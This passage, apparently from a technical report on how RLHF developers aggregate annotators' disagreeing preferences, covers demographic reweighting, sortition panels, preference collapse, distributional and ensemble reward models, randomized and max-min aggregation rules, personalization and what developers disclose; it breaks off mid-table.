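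A developer can't place people in a demographic group if they decline to state their demographics. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, left out judgments by such annotators when they drew their sample. That is convenient for research on demographics, but in preference training it would penalize people for protecting their privacy. If both members of N declined to state their group, dropping them would leave eight members of M, who favor the full joke by six to two. The developer could instead give people who decline a weight of 1, which assumes that the pool has the right number of them. It could also estimate their group from other information, but that would assign them an identity they chose not to disclose.

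### Groups with no annotators

Coverage means that every relevant part of the target population has some annotators. If a group has none, its post-stratification weight is its population share divided by zero, which is undefined. Assigning the group a large weight instead doesn't help, because there are no judgments to apply it to.

Suppose the target population is 50 percent M, 30 percent N and 20 percent a third group, O, which has no annotators. If the panel is right about M and N, supporters of the gentler joke in those groups make up 42.5 percent of the population, and supporters of the full joke make up 37.5 percent. O's preferences are unknown, so true support for the gentler joke lies between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. A developer who rescales M and N to fill the whole population would report 53 percent, which assumes that O splits in the same proportions as M and N combined. Hiring more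 annotators from M and N would make the 53 percent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range.

Coverage can also fail on individual items, even when the pool includes every group. Suppose the developer draws three of the ten panelists for each pair of jokes and keeps the weighted majority label. On 47 percent of the items, none of the three belongs to N, so N has no say and the weights make no difference. On another 47 percent, exactly one does, and that person always outvotes the two members of M by 2.5 to 1.25. Pooling the weighted comparisons avoids this if the reward model treats the items as similar enough to learn from all of them together.

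Recruitment is the only real remedy when a group is missing from the panel, and it also helps when a group is small. Three more annotators from M would raise the panel's effective sample size from 6.4 to 6.8, while three more from N would nearly double it, to 12.3.

### Copying existing judgments

Eckman and colleagues' PAIR method weights the training data by copying judgments. The developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant, and rounds each to a whole number, which is the number of times that judgment appears in the data. The joke panel's weights become 1 and 4 when multiplied by 1.6, so each judgment from M appears once and each from N appears four times. Each group then has eight entries, and the gentler joke wins by ten entries to six. The dataset now looks as if it came from 16 people, but the effective sample size is still 6.4.

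Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that people had already labeled for offensive language and, separately, for hate speech. They took 12 judgments per tweet and used the share that were positive to simulate a population of annotators, half lenient and half strict. A lenient annotator's chance of labeling a tweet offensive was that share minus a fixed amount, and a strict annotator's was that share plus the same amount. The amount ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

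They then built four versions of the training data for each task:

| Version | Lenient judgments per tweet | Strict judgments per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each version of the data. They measured calibration, here the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who had called it offensive. For offensive language, calibration was almost the same with the adjusted data as with the representative data. It was worse with the unbalanced versions, and the gap grew as the two kinds of annotator differed more.

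The F1 score, which measures yes-or-no accuracy, was nearly the same for all four versions. A model can predict a probability of 60 percent instead of 75 and still give the right yes-or-no answer, so accuracy is a poor test of whether annotators represent the population.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, which was much rarer, at about 17 percent of the judgments. Over part of the range, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of positive labels and the design of the simulation. The design alone could explain much of it. If 5 percent of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and the shift is 20 points, the rate for lenient annotators stops at zero while the rate for strict ones rises to 25 percent, so the simulated population averages 12.5 percent. But by the paper's definitions, the calibration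 measure still treats 5 percent as correct, so it penalizes the model for learning the simulated population's view. When the researchers looked only at tweets on which the original annotators had split between 40 and 60 percent, PAIR improved calibration for both tasks.

The offensive-language result shows that copying works when the developer has chosen the right attribute. The simulated annotators differed only by group, and the weights were based on the same groups. Real members of a group disagree with one another, so copying three people's judgments doesn't show what the rest of their group thinks.

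### Drawing a representative panel by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows sortition, the selection of people by lottery, from citizens' assemblies. Its algorithm assigns a probability to each possible panel that meets a set of demographic quotas. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest chance of selection for any individual is as high as the quotas permit, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on.

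A quota of equal numbers from M and N limits the joke panel to at most four people, both members of N and two of the eight from M. Each member of N is certain to be chosen and each member of M has a one-in-four chance, the same four-to-one ratio as the post-stratification weights. The developer can draw one panel and discard everyone else's judgments, which Sana and colleagues call a hard panel, or keep all ten annotators and weight each by their chance of selection, which makes a soft panel.

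Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over the lottery. An individual hard panel can still be unusual. Of the possible draws from the joke panel, 54 percent tie at two votes each, and the rest favor the gentler joke.

The researchers applied both methods to PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot conversations. Participants in several countries scored alternative responses at each turn and gave detailed demographic information, which few public preference datasets include. Sana and colleagues turned the scores into 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They took US adults as the target population and set quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, gender and age. Each quota applied to a single attribute, and "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no quota. The largest panel that could meet the quotas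 had 145 members.

They used DPO to train Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the hard and soft panels, they trained on all of PRISM without weights and on a US sample that PRISM's creators had marked as representative. They then tested the models against a 75-clause constitution, a list of principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project.

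That vote was the public's only part in the evaluation. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the answers to each question five times, with no human judges. The table shows the results for the largest models. An average model would outrank 2 of the other 4.

| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Other models outranked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
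| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The ranking was the same at all three model sizes. In direct comparisons between the largest models, the hard panel beat unweighted PRISM 61.8 percent of the time, and the soft panel beat it 52.0 percent of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness shifts a model toward the values of a representative public.

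The experiment gives only weak support for this. The soft panel is the cleanest test of weighting because it uses the same comparisons as the baseline, and it beats the baseline by only two percentage points. The soft panel first corrects for how many comparisons each person supplied and then applies the demographic weights, while the baseline does neither. The gain might therefore have come entirely from reducing the influence of prolific annotators.

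The hard panel's larger lead is hard to attribute to representativeness, since the soft panel pursues the same demographic target and did much worse. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's comparisons were used about 20 times and the full dataset's twice. When the researchers shortened training on the two small datasets, the models kept the same order and the gaps narrowed, but the hard panel's comparisons were still used more than 12 times. None of the five models was trained on a random panel of 145 people without quotas, which would have shown how much the quotas contributed. The researchers drew only one hard panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation in the rankings but not in who might have been drawn.

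Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's US group, and another 27 were from the UK, because the researchers matched US demographics without requiring US residence. A British retiree can fill an American quota for age, religion and marital status while having quite different views from Americans about speech or guns. Yet this panel outperformed PRISM's own US sample, which is odd if representing Americans was what mattered. The judge, GPT-5.2, may have preferred something else about the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, which shows that it is consistent but is little evidence of how the people who wrote the constitution would have ranked them.

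### How much disagreement demographics explain

Weighting by group makes sense only if group membership is related to people's judgments. Inferring an individual's behavior from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. On the joke panel, six of the eight members of M prefer the full joke, so a developer who treated M as a bloc would misrepresent the other two.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographics help to predict individuals' judgments. They used about 112,000 judgments by 5,002 people on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own judgments. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. This didn't improve predictions significantly, and control models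 using random groups of the same sizes did just as well. For women, the baseline, demographic and random-group models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on a version of F1 that counts toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

This shows that demographics add little once a model has a person's own record, which averaged 22 judgments, but they might still help predict the judgments of someone new. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined that case in *Beyond Demographics*, training Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including DICES, that covered judgments of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. When the annotators had already appeared in the training data with other texts, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, and adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more. When the annotators were new, the demographic details gave almost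 no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers found that the apparent benefit of demographics in the first test came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her individual habits from it. There was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a common profile.

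Both studies used only US annotators and a few broad attributes. A failure to predict might also reflect too little data. DICES has 104 annotators after quality checks, so very few people share any given combination of attributes. Even so, the results are evidence against using a language model to simulate groups missing from the annotator pool. If a model trained on real annotators learns so little from a demographic description, there is little reason to trust its simulation of a group with no annotators.

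Annotators' traits also explained only a few percent of the variance in harm ratings in the PluriHarms data. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined about 220,000 judgments from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Gender and ethnicity did little to explain whether an annotator gave the same label as a language model (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the text's difficulty, the annotator's sensitivity and the agreement within the annotator's group raised the figure to 0.213.

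That comparison concerns agreement between people and models, so it doesn't measure how far demographics explain disagreement among annotators. It may also understate the role of demographics. Alipour and colleagues measured sensitivity by ranking the annotators of each text according to how offensive they found it. If members of one ethnic group tend to find certain texts more offensive because of their experiences, part of the effect of ethnicity will be counted as sensitivity.

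### Why leaving out a group can still matter

A difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individual votes and still change which option wins. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and the gentler of two jokes is preferred by 45 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second. Group membership explains only 1.4 percent of the variance in votes. Knowing each person's group would let someone guess 56 percent of votes correctly, compared with 51 percent if they always guessed the gentler joke. But the gentler joke wins with 51 percent when both groups vote and loses with 45 percent when only the first does. A developer who hired ten thousand annotators from the first group alone would be very confident in a majority preference that the full population doesn't share.

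Averages over a whole dataset can also hide large differences on particular topics. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) note that some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to find content that attacks them more toxic than others do. They expected their demographic components to be more useful on data about the relevant groups. If most prompts in a dataset are about cooking and spreadsheets, raters' religion will explain almost none of the overall disagreement, but it may still explain much of the disagreement over jokes about a religion. The developer could recruit more followers of that religion for such prompts and keep the same rater pool for everything else.

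Some group-level patterns persist across datasets. Alipour and colleagues found that models matched Black annotators less well than White ones in all five datasets when each group's ratings were averaged, though most other demographic differences were inconsistent. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four small language models with human annotators on four content-moderation datasets and also reports a consistent mismatch with particular demographic groups. The researchers suspect that the models inherited it from pretraining text. If so, reweighting annotators would address only part of the problem, but leaving those groups out of the pool would mean that their disagreement with the models went unrecorded.

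Another argument for inclusion doesn't depend on prediction. People born in March probably vote much like everyone else, so an election that excluded them would almost certainly have the same result. They would still have a legitimate complaint, because they would have had no say in a decision that applied to them. Reweighting can't address that complaint, since it only gives more influence to people who already have a vote.

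## Methods that keep disagreement

After aggregation, training a policy on the reward model's scores can nearly eliminate the response that 40 percent of annotators prefer. This can happen even if the developer recruited annotators from every part of the target population, kept all their votes, and fit a reward model that represents the 60 to 40 split exactly.

### How optimization turns a split into near certainty

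Take two responses that the starting model gives equally often. Let p be the trained model's probability of giving the more popular one, and Δ the gap between their rewards. Standard training looks for the p that maximizes

p · Δ − (1/β) · [p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p))]

The first term is the expected reward, counted from the reward of the less popular response. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its even start, and β is the optimization strength, as before. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

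Δ = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives p / (1 − p) = e^(β · Δ)

This is the formula for the trained policy from the start of the report, applied to two responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 to 40 split means Δ = ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so the odds in favor of the popular response are 1.5 raised to the power β.

| Optimization strength (β) | Popular response, if the starting model gives both equally often | Popular response, if the starting model gives it 20% of the time |
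|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

Only one of these six policies matches the annotators. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that even a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy always gives the majority's preferred response, even if only 51 percent prefer it. A penalty slows the collapse but brings in the starting model's bias, as the right-hand column shows. Stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the training target is itself biased.

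Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety. The reward for each response becomes r(x, y) − ln π(y | x), which adds more for responses the model is less likely to give. The same calculation then yields p / (1 − p) = e^Δ, a 60 to 40 split regardless of the starting model. Most possible strings of words are not sensible text, so they restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language.

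The tests of preference matching used two small models that are now long out of date, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model, where 0 is an exact match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29 percent) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41 percent), but neither policy came close to an exact match.

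The reward model can also be the wrong thing to match. A reward model fitted to the joke panel's pooled comparisons scores the gentler joke higher, although most annotators rank the full joke first. Preference matching prevents further loss of disagreement during optimization, but it can't undo the Borda count that produced the scores.

A method can keep disagreement in the labels, the reward model or the policy, but it can lose at one stage what it kept at an earlier one. Every method also needs a rule for deciding what the user sees.

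### One prediction per annotator

The most direct way to avoid merging the labels is to predict each annotator's judgment separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, an early example, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a classifier with one output per annotator. The outputs shared an underlying language model that learned from everyone's labels, while each annotator's final layer learned only from that person's labels.

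Part of their motivation was consistency. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and different annotators judge each post. One majority may call it hate speech and the other may not, even though every annotator was consistent. A model trained on the majority labels then gets contradictory examples. A model trained on each annotator's labels, with the annotator identified, can learn both standards.

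Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labeled for hate speech by a pool of 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. To compare their model with one trained on majority labels, they took a majority vote among its 18 predictions, one for each annotator. Their model's F1 score was 59.5, against 57.3 for the majority-label model, and it took about 22 minutes to train instead of 20. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave a lower F1 score of 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labeled too few posts.

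The new model's F1 score was higher because it was right more often when it flagged a post (59 percent of the time, up from 50). But it caught only 60 percent of the posts that the annotators' majority had called hateful, down from 69. One post it missed said that it was OK to be a Nazi. Everyone who had labeled the post called it hateful, but the model predicted that only 44 percent of annotators would, so it cleared the post.

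On a second dataset, covering six emotions, the new model beat the ordinary one on two emotions, or on four when the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels. Most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The new model's benefit was clearer in measuring disagreement on the Gab posts, where the spread among its predictions for different annotators tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A platform could use this spread to send contested posts to human moderators.

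This approach postpones aggregation. Davani and colleagues used a majority vote at the end but left developers free to choose another rule. In jury learning, for example, the developer picks a simulated jury, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the outcome. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues similarly predicted how members of the group that a text targets would rate it.

In jury learning, whoever chooses the jury can influence the result. A simulated jury with equal numbers from groups M and N would on average favor the gentler version of the joke by 62.5 to 37.5 percent, as the demographic weights did. The advantage over weighting the training data is that the developer can change the jury without training a new model, and outsiders can ask what a different jury would have decided. But like weighting, jury learning can't supply the views of a group with no annotators.

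### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning keeps disagreement in the reward model and needs no record of who judged what. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 along with their version of the Borda theorem. Instead of one score, each response gets a distribution of scores, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted share of annotators who prefer y to y′ is then

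Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y′)²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. When people disagree sharply about a response, a large σ pulls its predicted votes toward an even split.

The researchers tested whether this method could detect hidden disagreement in the Anthropic data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than disagreement about the same response. The share was 89 percent for the helpfulness judgments alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone, but 53 percent for the pooled data. The method had detected the mixture without using labels for which standard each judgment followed.

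They also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model, which assigned probabilities to a fixed set of scores, did so for 32.1 percent when they ranked answers by average score, but for only 13.4 percent when they ranked answers by the lowest 1 percent of each distribution. With the second ranking, it identified the more helpful of two ordinary answers 66.2 percent of the time, two percentage points less often than the ordinary model.

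Ranking by the lowest scores comes close to letting the harshest critic decide. That is reasonable for instructions on building a weapon, but it would heavily penalize any joke that a few people dislike. The method also cannot distinguish a conflict of values from ambiguity or error.

The formula also treats disagreement about one response as unrelated to disagreement about another, even when the same annotators object to both. Suppose the developer compares two wordings of the full joke, one slightly better than the other. Annotators disagree about whether to tell the joke at all, but everyone prefers the better wording. If the means are half a point apart and both standard deviations are 1, the formula predicts that only 64 percent will choose the better wording.

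### Ensembles that match the vote splits

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of weighted reward functions. Each function ranks responses consistently, and together they should reproduce the split in annotators' votes, a property the researchers call pairwise calibration. If 60 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, the functions that rank it higher should hold 60 percent of the weight.

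Two functions reproduce all three vote splits on the joke panel exactly, whereas the best single Bradley–Terry model was off by 18 points on each. The first function has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the full joke first, the gentler joke second and the refusal third. The second has a weight of 0.4 and ranks the gentler joke first, the refusal second and the full joke third.

A real population may have as many rankings as people, but matching its vote shares approximately takes far fewer functions. If each of k functions copies the preferences of one annotator drawn at random, the ensemble's vote share on any pair has a variance of at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions keep the typical error to ten percentage points or less. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that the number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error.

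Finding an ensemble that matches the vote shares perfectly is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known shares. The researchers therefore build the ensemble step by step, training each new reward model on the errors left by the ones before it. Their ensembles contained models that differed from one another, and had lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward function. A deterministic function is easy to beat on calibration because it puts all its weight on one side of every pair, so it is off by at least 40 points on a 60 to 40 split. A Bradley–Terry model is harder to beat because it can predict 60 percent.

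An ensemble can match the votes perfectly and still misrepresent the people who cast them. Suppose all three votes on the jokes were evenly split. An ensemble of A–B–C and C–B–A would match them, but so would an ensemble of B–A–C and C–A–B. If the developer then lets each function choose its favorite response, the first ensemble tells the full joke, A, half the time, while the second never does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell which ensemble is accurate from votes without identities, and they aim only to find one that fits.

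A calibrated ensemble may also include reward functions with extreme or harmful preferences. The researchers measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator and prove that dropping the most extreme functions need not worsen calibration much. This guarantee is weakest where people disagree most. If annotators agree with each other 73 percent of the time, as InstructGPT's did, every reward function disagrees with a random annotator on at least 16 percent of comparisons. The proof then allows a typical error of about 19 points in the worst case for any cutoff low enough to exclude a function.

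More importantly, the test identifies unpopular functions, which are not always the harmful ones. A function that agrees with nearly everyone about cooking and spreadsheets but favors helping stalkers would pass easily if few requests involve stalking, while a function that represents a small community's unusual but harmless tastes across many topics might fail. A developer who wants to exclude harmful preferences needs a separate standard of harm.

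Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy for each reward function in the ensemble. The system can then show the user several policies' answers or merge them into a consensus statement. Alternatively, it can use a single policy, either the one that best fits the user's stated preferences or one drawn at random in proportion to its weight.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some methods put randomness into the aggregation rule. One is the maximal lottery, which can be defined by a game in which two players each assign a probability to every response. A referee uses these probabilities to draw one response for each player, then asks a randomly chosen annotator which is better. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that wins at least half the time on average, whatever probabilities the opponent chooses.

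Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to play this game against an opposing policy. It uses only the probability that annotators prefer one response to another, instead of a score for each response, so it can represent majority cycles that a reward model can't. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random.

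On the joke panel, the maximal lottery selects the full joke every time, because the full joke wins 60 percent of the votes against either alternative. It never selects the smaller camp's preferred response, just like an ordinary majority vote. The same happens with any Condorcet winner, even one that wins each contest by 51 to 49. The lottery divides probability among several responses only when no Condorcet winner exists.

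The shares don't simply reflect how many people support each response. If, in the earlier cycle with three camps, four people rank the jokes A–B–C, three B–C–A and three C–A–B, then A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The maximal lottery gives A and C 40 percent each and B 20 percent, although B and C are each the first choice of three people. B gets less because it serves only to offset C's advantage over A, which is narrow.

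Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a self-play method of this kind in the color experiment described earlier, in which three of five people put blue first. Unlike the RLHF model, the self-play model answered blue with a probability close to 1 whether or not the data included green. When the preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, it chose each color about a third of the time. The experiment shows that training can follow the rule, but it doesn't show how the rule performs on real disputes.

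Supporters value maximal lotteries as a better form of majority rule. Adding near-duplicates or a losing option doesn't change the result the way it does under the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule to satisfy suitable counterparts of Arrow's conditions. The rule also achieves the best possible distortion bound. These are strong reasons to prefer it when a majority should decide, but weak ones if the aim is for a 40 percent minority of annotators to have some effect on the answers.

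### Drawing an annotator at random

Under random dictatorship, the developer draws an annotator at random for each request, and the assistant gives the response that person prefers. If 60 percent of the annotators prefer a full joke and 40 percent prefer a gentler one, the assistant tells each joke at those rates. Despite its name, the rule isn't a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, since nobody's preferences always prevail.

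Picking one annotator by lottery also removes the incentive to lie. An annotator's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then an honest report produces the response they like best. If all the annotators agree, the result is the same whoever is picked.

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, a developer can use a single model instead of building one for every annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this model's own randomness can replace the lottery's draw and give everyone the same expected result, exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

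They also find that ordinary RLHF, at an optimization strength of 1, already acts like a lottery among annotators in its average effects. At that strength, the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that its fitted reward model predicts. On the same mix of requests as in training, this gives each person the same average utility as drawing an annotator for each request and following that person's recorded choice. Stronger optimization moves RLHF toward the collapse described above.

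Random dictatorship yields lower average utility than the policy that maximizes total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the two using preferences they estimated from each participant's real choices in four areas. They measured utility as the gain over choosing at random between the two options.

| Decision | Utility lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
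|---|---|---|
| Allocating kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Choosing chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Distributing donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

A gap of 60 points means an average vote of 80 to 20. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. The chatbot figure comes from 2,387 annotators in several countries, but the food figure comes from only 19 people. All the figures depend on the assumption that consistent choices are a sign of strong preferences.

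In theory, the loss can be almost total when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference in the other direction. The lottery usually draws someone from the large group, so the small group loses a lot while the others gain only slightly. The researchers did not find this pattern in their four datasets.

A more serious objection is that random choice serves harmful preferences in proportion to their frequency. If 1 percent of annotators want an assistant to help someone track a former partner, random dictatorship provides that help in one out of a hundred such requests. A user who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it at least once.

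Defenders of randomized methods can reply that developers should sample only from acceptable responses. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling policies mainly for creative work, such as stories and images, where responses must be varied but still meet safety constraints. This restriction resolves the stalking case but not the joke, because the annotators disagree about whether the full joke is acceptable. Someone still has to decide which responses are acceptable before developers can sample from them.

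### Protecting the people who lose most

Max-min training scores a policy by its result for the worst-off person or group. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to language models. The developer needs a separate utility estimate for each group, and the estimates must be comparable.

The table compares max-min with other rules under the joke panel's two sets of ratings. For each policy, it shows the share of full jokes (the rest are gentler jokes) and the average rating each camp would give the policy's answers.

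| Rule | If the four detest the full joke | Ratings of the six and the four | If the six love the full joke | Ratings of the six and the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 0% | 5.0 and 9.0 | 100% | 10.0 and 2.0 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 6.0 and 0.0 | 100% | 10.0 and 2.0 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 5.6 and 3.6 | 60% | 6.8 and 2.8 |
| Max-min | 40% | 5.4 and 5.4 | 20% | 3.6 and 3.6 |

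When the six love the full joke, each of them loses 6.4 points under max-min compared with always telling it, while each of the four gains only 1.6. The size of the smaller camp makes no difference, so even a tiny minority has close to a veto over the full joke. If four people in ten thousand held the minority view, the assistant would still give the gentler joke 80 percent of the time.

The rule also rewards people for exaggerating their dissatisfaction. If the four falsely rated the gentler joke 1 and the other two responses 0, they would be the worst-off group under every policy. The assistant would then always tell the gentler joke, which they really rate 4.

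Harm bounds are a more flexible form of protection. The developer maximizes total utility while keeping everyone's utility at or above a set floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Unlike demographic weights, this extra weight depends on how badly the policy would treat each person. Max-min is the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as possible.

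A natural minimum standard is that nobody should do worse than if the model chose between responses at random. If the standard covers a single pair of responses that people disagree about, the model must choose each one half the time, because favoring either one leaves some people worse off. The standard is much less restrictive if it covers everything a person asks, since someone who loses on jokes may gain on other topics.

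In the data on chatbot responses, maximizing total utility, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. Harm bounds kept everyone above the floor but lowered average utility, and a higher floor lowered it further. A few annotators accounted for most of that drop. If one of them left the dataset, everyone else gained, so the veto objection applies to harm bounds too.

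Wojtowicz and colleagues offer several ways to limit that power. The developer can lower the floor, for instance by letting each person lose up to 5 percent of the most they could have gained. It can also cap how much everyone else loses when one person is accommodated. Or it can assume some public spirit, meaning that people should accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough. When the six love the full joke, always telling it instead of tossing a coin takes one point from each of the four and raises the panel's average by two. A rule that requires people to accept such an exchange would allow the full joke every time.

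These settings give a lot of power to whoever chooses them. The researchers reply that this power isn't new, since ordinary RLHF already assigns weights through the choice of annotators and distributes harm among people. Their framework makes those consequences visible, but they leave open who should decide. I find this a convincing defense of stating a floor openly, but it doesn't support any particular floor.

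### One answer for everyone or one for each user

Personalization avoids much of the conflict. If the assistant can tell which kind of joke a user likes, it can give the full joke to the six and the gentler one to the four, without a lottery or a veto. If the four detest the full joke, the panel's average rating is then 7.2, compared with 6.6 under the best shared policy. If the six love it, the average is 7.6, compared with 6.8.

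Davani and colleagues suggested that international platforms could adjust one model to different value systems without retraining it for each culture. A developer can also fit a model to each individual, but few users supply enough judgments for that. Halpern and colleagues note that such methods often need strong assumptions about how users resemble one another, or adapt only part of the model. Grouping users by demographics needs less data but misses much of the disagreement within each group.

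The main objection is that a personalized assistant may show people only what they already agree with. Its answers across all users would still reflect the annotators' disagreement, but individual users would not see it. For example, a user who prefers one-sided political answers would get them every time and might never learn that other users see something different.

Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small because of this concern. A few broad policies can't cater to every individual bias, and each has to reflect views that many people share. This limits how finely an assistant can tailor its answers, but a user who always chooses the same policy still sees only one perspective. Showing several answers side by side addresses the problem more directly, but it takes more computation and more of the user's time, and it makes little sense for requests such as telling a joke.

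Personalization also assumes that only the user is affected. The ratings in the example measure how much annotators like the answers they receive, but some of the four may object to the assistant telling the full joke to anybody, perhaps because they belong to the religion it mocks. Giving them a gentler joke doesn't address that objection. One could reply that people shouldn't have a say over what others read in private, but that position is contested, and a developer who personalizes has adopted it.

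Other decisions can't vary by user. If a platform uses a model to decide whether to remove a public post, the post stays up or comes down for everyone. A hospital can't allocate the same kidney according to each patient's preferred rule. When someone asks for help finding a former partner's address, the former partner has more at stake than the user, so the user's account settings shouldn't decide the answer. In these cases the developer needs a shared rule and can preserve the disagreement only by recording it alongside the decision.

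## What developers disclose about aggregation

If a developer records the disagreement behind a shared decision and keeps the record private, outsiders can see which response won but can't check whether another aggregation rule would have produced a different winner. The developer has to publish enough for them to redo the count under a rule of their choosing. Naming the rule isn't enough, because a reader who knows only that the developer used a majority vote can't tell whether the vote was 6 to 4 or 10 to 0.

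### What an outsider needs

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which dataset creators release human judgments. The table applies them to the joke panel.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can work out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | The full joke wins both its contests | One vote was unanimous and two were close |
| Vote splits | The gentler joke wins the Borda count, and loses its lead if the refusal is left out | Who cast the votes |
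| Annotator-level data | How the result changes without any one annotator | How groups M and N voted |
| Annotator-level data with groups | The gentler joke wins a majority vote weighted to the target population | How strongly anyone felt |

Prabhakaran and colleagues urge dataset creators to release annotator-level data and let the people who use the data choose the aggregation rule. They also ask creators to document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them.

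Even complete annotator-level data covers only the judgments that the developer kept and the comparisons that it commissioned. An outsider therefore needs some further records:

- Ties and dropped items: when the developer drops every case in which two panelists disagree, the full joke's share of the labels rises from 60 to 71 percent. If the developer also reports how many cases it dropped, a reader can count one vote for each side in every such case and recover the panel's real split.
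- Adjudication records and guidelines: the original judgments, the adjudicator's ruling and the guidelines in force at the time show which disputes the annotators settled and which someone settled for them.
- Weights and target population: with both, a reader can substitute another population, such as a country's adults for the assistant's current users.
- Groups without annotators: a table of results by group simply has no row for a group that nobody recruited, so the developer has to name the missing groups.
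- Sampling of candidate responses: pooled comparisons on the joke panel favor the gentler joke only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidates. A reader can't test for this without knowing where the candidates came from and how often each kind appeared.
- Machine suggestions: Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a model has proposed. They report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing. Two annotators who accept the same suggestion will agree with each other even if neither has formed a view.

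### What an agreement figure leaves out

Klie and colleagues found that dataset creators often report how much their annotators agreed without interpreting the number. Readers can't do much with that number alone. Here are three invented panels of ten annotators. In each, two annotators chosen at random agree 80 percent of the time.

| Panel | Votes | Who dissents |
|---|---|---|
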